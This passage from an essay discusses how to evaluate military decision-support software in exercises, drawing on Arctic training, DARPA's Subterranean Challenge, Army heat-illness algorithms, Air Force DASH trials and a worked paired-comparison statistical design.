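Defenders of human review would reply that these are arguments for better-trained people, who can notice things that no model has data about. The Government of Canada's *The Great Equalizer* (2026) describes Arctic training at Resolute Bay, where leadership passed to whoever had experience in the moment, including medics, instructors and Canadian Rangers (reservists from remote communities). Their skill "prevented small mistakes from becoming serious injuries". It also credits Inuit communities with long-standing knowledge of snow, weather, movement and rest. It gives no count of the mistakes prevented, but someone who has lived on the ice would plausibly question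 a route that looks fine on a summer map.

Moerbe notes that Swedish conscripts attached to an American unit in Alaska had no cold injuries, while scores of their American peers needed medical attention. He implies that good habits protected the Swedes, which may be true, but they were a single platoon and could also have been lucky. A platoon of 35 soldiers, each with a one-in-20 chance of injury (both invented figures), would have no injuries about 17% of the time.

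The case of the brigade commander whose plan failed in neck-deep snow shows more clearly that people can contribute by observing conditions in person. He commanded an Arctic brigade, but his unit learned how deep the snow was in that spot only by going there. Moerbe also writes that even experienced cold-weather staffs can miscalculate supplies, and he stresses that scouts are still needed on the ground.

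A reviewer's access to independent evidence can therefore matter more than his rank or his years in the cold. Suppose that software is right in 80% of cases when it calls a valley passable. An officer checks its answer on the same map, and agrees 90% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, because the map misleads them both. His agreement raises the chance that the valley is passable only from 80% to

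(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 84%

A scout who has stood in the valley might agree with the software 95% of the time when it is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong. His agreement raises the chance that the software is right to 99% (all these figures are invented). The scout may be colder and more tired than the officer, but noticing neck-deep snow takes far less concentration than finding a faint error in a picture. He needs time to get there and a working radio to report what he found.

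## Can an exercise be designed to give test evidence?

A scout's report of neck-deep snow can correct a route planner and also help test it. If someone compares the report with the planner's answer and records whether they agree, the exercise has produced one scored trial. People who take a middle position in the dispute would build many such comparisons into an exercise, so that it trains the brigade and gives testers evidence at the same time.

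Before the exercise, the organisers would write down their questions and pass marks. During it, they would log all the software's inputs and outputs and everything users do in response, while other people independently record where the vehicles and troops really are. The software would start in shadow mode, with nobody acting on its output. Later, some staff would work with it and others without it. The organisers would also cut links and sensors on a schedule, and pool the results of several exercises. Three American programmes have already tried parts of this plan.

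### Robots in a surveyed tunnel

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge, in which teams of robots searched tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves for objects. *ArtPlanner* (2023) describes the final in Louisville, Kentucky, on 21–23 September 2021. Eight teams each had two 30-minute preliminary rounds and a decisive 60-minute run on a course they didn't know.

The teams knew the scoring rule in advance. According to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021), a team earned a point by naming the right type of object and placing it within five metres of its true position, and lost a point for reporting the same object twice. Only one person per team could control the robots and see their data. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that in the winning team, this person could accept,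 reject or reclassify each detection. The job was therefore close to decision support. DARPA released the true positions only after the final, so no team could tune its software to them.

Ground truth of this quality exposes errors that nobody would notice during a run. After an earlier round, the CERBERUS team compared its robots' position estimates with DARPA's maps. *CERBERUS* (2022) reports that one robot's estimate had drifted, especially during quick turns on the spot, though it was still within five metres at the end of the run. A larger error of the same kind could lead a drone to place a vehicle in the wrong valley.

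Good logs also show how much of a result came from the software and how much from people. Team MARBLE, another finalist, scored 18 objects. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that seven of them came from video that the robots sent back, and that the supervisor stepped in manually five times. Someone who saw only the final score could not tell that the detection software accounted for at most 11 of the objects.

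The final still couldn't show how much the software added, because nobody searched the course without it. The final also put less strain on communications than MARBLE had expected. Testers who want to know how a system copes with a bad link therefore have to cut the link themselves. If they choose the times at random, some cuts will fall on clear days, and they can separate the effect of losing the link from the effect of the storms that normally cause the loss.

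### A thermometer inside the soldier

The US Army has collected data on heat illness during real training. *Wearable device helps predict heat illness during intense training* (South, 2024) describes a chest strap, a phone app and algorithms that warn when someone is getting too hot. The app can follow up to 500 people and marks each as green, yellow or red. Since 2018, researchers have sampled data from about 14,000 troops on marches, runs and selection courses. The Marine Corps has used the system since 2021 in the three-day field event that ends recruit training.

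Mark Buller, the Army physiologist who presented the system, also helped to develop ECTemp, an algorithm that estimates core temperature from heart rate. *Validation of the ECTemp™ algorithm in construction workers* describes it as a Kalman filter, a method that blends a prediction with a new measurement and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. In simplified form, each minute it calculates

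new estimate = prediction + K × (measured heart rate − heart rate expected at the predicted temperature)

where K is the weight on the measurement. Suppose that K is 0.001 °C per beat, the prediction is 38.0 °C, the expected heart rate is 130 and the measured rate is 150 (all invented). The new estimate is 38.02 °C. A moment of fright hardly moves it, but 20 minutes of a racing heart adds a few tenths of a degree. A later version added an S-shaped curve to improve the estimates at the extremes.

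Heart rate depends on more than heat, so someone has to check the estimate against a thermometer. Researchers often use a pill that the volunteer swallows and that transmits the temperature of the gut. In the study of construction workers, food and drink could disturb the pill's readings while it was still in the stomach, so the researchers discarded readings of zero and jumps of 0.5 °C or more. Most of the bad readings came early in the shift, so swallowing the pill earlier would probably have prevented many of them.

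Pills are also awkward for everyday use. They typically require the wearer to carry a data logger, which is impractical in contact sports such as American football, according to *Test and Evaluation of Heart Rate Derived Core Temperature Algorithms*. Estimating core temperature from heart rate avoids that problem, but even a fairly accurate estimate can miss people in danger. Suppose the estimate is within 0.5 °C of the true temperature 80% of the time, and the other 20% of estimates are split evenly between too low and too high (invented figures). If the alarm goes off at 39.5 °C, a single reading would miss about one in ten people whose true temperature was 40 °C, though a repeat reading would catch some of them.

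The estimate also needs a starting temperature. *A Heart Rate Based Algorithm to Estimate Core Temperature Responses* used 37.0 °C for every athlete, because the true value is usually unknown in the field. Unusual clothing is another likely source of error. Hunt, Buller and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of a noninvasive estimation of deep body temperature*, tested the estimate on eight men walking on a treadmill in bomb-disposal suits. The suits are a sensible choice of hard case, but the sample was small and the algorithm's developer was a co-author. Altitude would be another hard case, because thin air raises the heart rate at a given effort and could make the algorithm overestimate body temperature.

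*Data-driven estimation of core body temperature during physical activity under heat exposure* runs 14 published models, including Buller's, on the same two datasets. It scores detection of dangerous temperatures separately from average error, which matters because a model can follow ordinary temperatures closely and still miss the few that lead to heatstroke.

The heat work also shows a limit of shadow mode. Buller says that the system has raised the alarm before an illness happened, in time for someone to act. But if a medic cools a recruit after an alarm, nobody learns whether he would have collapsed. Hiding the alarms would settle the question, but no responsible commander would allow it. The pill helps because it shows whether the recruit was really hot, even if the medic then cools him. A vehicle detector's warnings can safely be hidden in an exercise because the enemy is simulated.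 Its developers could follow the Swiss avalanche researchers, who ran their model live for three winters before forecasters used it.

### Plans by people and plans by machines

The US Air Force has come closest to a comparison with and without the software, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It held three rounds in Las Vegas in 2025, all using simulated battles. Companies wrote software on the spot for battle managers, who decide which aircraft or other forces should deal with which problem.

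*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the April round, the battle managers worked first alone and then with the new tools, on "similar but not identical" scenarios. With the tools, decisions took a seventh of the time and the number of valid solutions tripled, while the machines' error rate was on par with people's. In July the task was to match weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did, with similar accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. Before a known fix, 70% of the solutions from one company's tool were valid. At that rate, a user would have about 90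 invalid options for each problem, though the software did rank its suggestions.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans in the September round were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's. The people took about 19 minutes, and the machines took less than one.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and replaced the data those people knew with unclassified stand-ins. The winning company had reformatted the whole briefing package so that its software could read it. The 48% and 97% figures therefore compare people in an unfamiliar job with a machine whose developers had prepared it well.

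Luck can inflate the score when an exercise reports the best result from several tools. Suppose six tools each produce 20 plans, and every plan has an 80% chance of being valid (invented figures). The chance that at least one tool scores 95% or more is about 35%. A fair comparison would pick the best tool on one set of problems and score it on another.

Who judged the plans matters as much as the figures, because a plan has no known correct answer to check it against. Henley mentions an "assessment team" for the April round, and Breaking Defense says only that the Air Force evaluated the September plans. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* says that members of the sponsoring team considered the tools' speed, correctness and completeness at a forerunner in 2024. None of these accounts names the judges or says whether they knew which plans came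 from a machine. If they knew, a judge who favoured or distrusted the tools could have shifted the percentages without meaning to.

The Army had already shown how to prevent that. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes a trial of CADET, an older planning aid, on five brigade-sized scenarios. The researchers put CADET's plans and the staff's plans into the same visual style and assigned them at random to nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels. The officers gave both kinds almost the same grades, though CADET's plans took about 20 minutes and the staff's about 16 person-hours. These controls make the result easier to believe than the 97% against 48%.

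The order of the trials matters too. If people always work without the software first, improvement from practice can be mistaken for an effect of the software. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain at a follow-on experiment in May 2026 said his team had needed up to an hour for one task a week earlier and now finished five or six in that time. Some of the gain may have come from a week's experience. Using separate teams doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes another CADET trial, in which eight officers used decision aids and eight worked by hand. With only one team on each side, a difference could reflect the officers' talent, so the teams need to swap methods.

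DASH provides the least evidence about harsh conditions. In September, people introduced the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said that some plans from the July round weren't completely viable. His example was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon under cloud cover.

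### What the Alaska exercise would need to add

JPMRC 26-02 had the weather that DASH lacked, and its staff collected a lot of data. Moerbe cites duty logs, observers' reports timed at 0500 and 1230, readings from an airfield weather station, drone reports, requests for medical evacuation and a record of snowplough use. The exercise also already used pass marks for soldiers, though not for decision-support systems. Observers filled in a "GO / NO-GO" card for the main air assault, which failed on several tasks after low cloud stopped most of the second lift.

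To score software such as a vehicle detector, the staff would have to extend the records roughly as follows:

| Needed | Reported for February 2026 | To add |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Airfield readings, snow depth, visibility | Conditions where each drone flies |
| Ground truth | Sensor data, logs, daily simulated losses | Every vehicle's position, on one shared clock |
| Software | Observers' remarks on reliance on Maven | Every input and output, with the version number |
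| Users | Observers' reports, units' own reviews | What each user saw, accepted, changed or ignored |
| Missing data | Notes that weather stopped flights | Every request that got no answer, and why |
| Standard | GO / NO-GO cards for units | Pass marks for the software |

Testers need the shared clock because a vehicle at 30 km/h moves 500 metres in a minute, so even a one-minute error can make a correct detection look like a false alarm. A historian can tolerate larger discrepancies, such as the one in Moerbe's paper, where the day-by-day table puts the main air assault on 21 February and the discussion of the scorecard puts it on the 22nd.

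The staff may already have some of the missing records. They counted 49 destroyed vehicles on 15 February alone, so they were tracking what happened to individual vehicles, and the sensor data may include their positions. If so, the most expensive part of the work is partly done.

### Forty paired decisions

Suppose an aid suggests which of several valleys holds the enemy's main force. Ten times in each exercise, two small groups of officers receive the same reports and images at the same time. A coin toss decides which group also gets the aid. Each group writes down its choice of valley before it sees the other's answer, and trackers on the opposing force later show who was right. The weather, the enemy and the hour are the same for both groups, so none of these can explain a difference between their answers.

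Four winter exercises yield 40 pairs, which might come out like this:

| | Right without aid | Wrong without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right with aid | 21 | 11 |
| Wrong with aid | 3 | 5 |

With the aid, the officers were right 32 times (80%), and without it 24 times (60%). In 26 pairs both groups did equally well or badly, so those pairs don't favour either side. The other 14 split 11 to 3 in favour of the aid. If the aid made no difference, each of the 14 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

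2 × (364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 5.7%

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 11, 12, 13 or 14 heads. Under the usual 5% rule, this result just fails. A split of 10 to 2, with the same gain of eight right answers, would pass at 3.9%. This method is the exact form of McNemar's test, and the organisers would have to choose it, and the 5%, before the first winter.

The next table shows how often a test with 40 pairs would detect a real improvement, assuming that the pairs are independent and that in 5% of them only the group without the aid is right.

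| True accuracy without and with aid | Chance of detecting the gain |
|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 17% |
| 60% and 80% | 57% |
| 60% and 90% | 86% |

Four winters of work would therefore probably detect a huge improvement but miss a modest one. A result that isn't statistically significant wouldn't show that the aid is useless. To have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gain, the organisers would need roughly 160 pairs, or 16 exercises.

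The 57% chance of detecting the 20-point gain is optimistic. If results within the same exercise have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size drops to about 21 and that chance falls to roughly 22%. If eight of the 40 pairs fall in poor visibility, an analysis of those eight alone would have only about a 2% chance of detecting even a rise from 60% to 90%. The design also could not rule out rare disasters, since 40 decisions without a dangerous recommendation would exclude only rates of such recommendations above about 7%.

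A tester can learn more from each pair by recording not just whether each group's answer was right, but also details such as how many kilometres it was from the enemy or how long it took. The software will also make thousands of individual detections, so the same exercises can measure the detector more precisely than they measure the officers. If an aid is so good that commanders call it transformative, 40 pairs should usually be enough to show the improvement.

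### Objections from the people who run exercises

Measurement takes time away from training. A Canadian battalion used JPMRC 26-02 to certify its readiness, and its commander could fairly object if a tester cut his links on the day that decided the certification. A second group of six officers for ten days would take 60 person-days per exercise, or six for each pair of decisions. But the design needs only about one paired decision a day, and the officers in the second group would be practising their own jobs. The organisers can present the cuts as jamming, which the brigade has to train for anyway, and keep them out of the hours that count towards certification.

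Good performance is also hard to define during a mock battle. Schreiber and Bennett, who worked on measuring combat pilots' skills during training exercises, point out that events change quickly and many players affect one another. Researchers have often relied on experts' ratings instead. Whether a brigade fought well is a matter of opinion, so it is more practical to ask narrower questions with factual answers, such as whether the enemy was in the northern valley at noon.

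Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a table of what a detector misses in fog would be useful to an enemy. DASH avoided the problem by using unclassified data, which let six companies take part but made the task less realistic. For a real system, the armed forces could publish the questions, the method and the number of trials in advance, but give the results only to cleared evaluators outside the unit. The public would know that the system had been tested but not how well it did, and would have to trust the evaluators.

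Safety rules will still stop exercises in the worst weather, however well they are planned, but some measurement can continue. When the cold forced units in Alaska to shelter on 20 February, officers in heated tents could have worked through recorded cases with known answers, on the same equipment and with the same lack of sleep. Cameras and radios left outside could have kept recording. This would test less than a moving brigade would, but it would still produce some data.

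The hardest objection is that the software may change between exercises, or even during them. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that developers at the July DASH round sat beside the users and altered their code as they went. If developers retrain a decision aid every 90 days, testing it over four winters would cover perhaps four versions. All but the last would be obsolete, and the pooled result would describe an average of the four.

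Organisers can keep the system at one version throughout each exercise, though this leaves known faults unfixed for ten days. They can also keep every raw image with its matching ground truth and run each new version on the whole collection. A detector from the fourth winter would then be scored on all four winters, including any rare storm recorded in the first. These scores are useful only if the developers don't train on the images.

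However, replay doesn't work for the comparison between officers, because an officer in the first winter reacted to the advice he saw, and nobody can know what he would have done with better advice. The tester needs new decisions by people in the cold for each major new version. At ten decisions a winter, he may never collect enough before the next version arrives.
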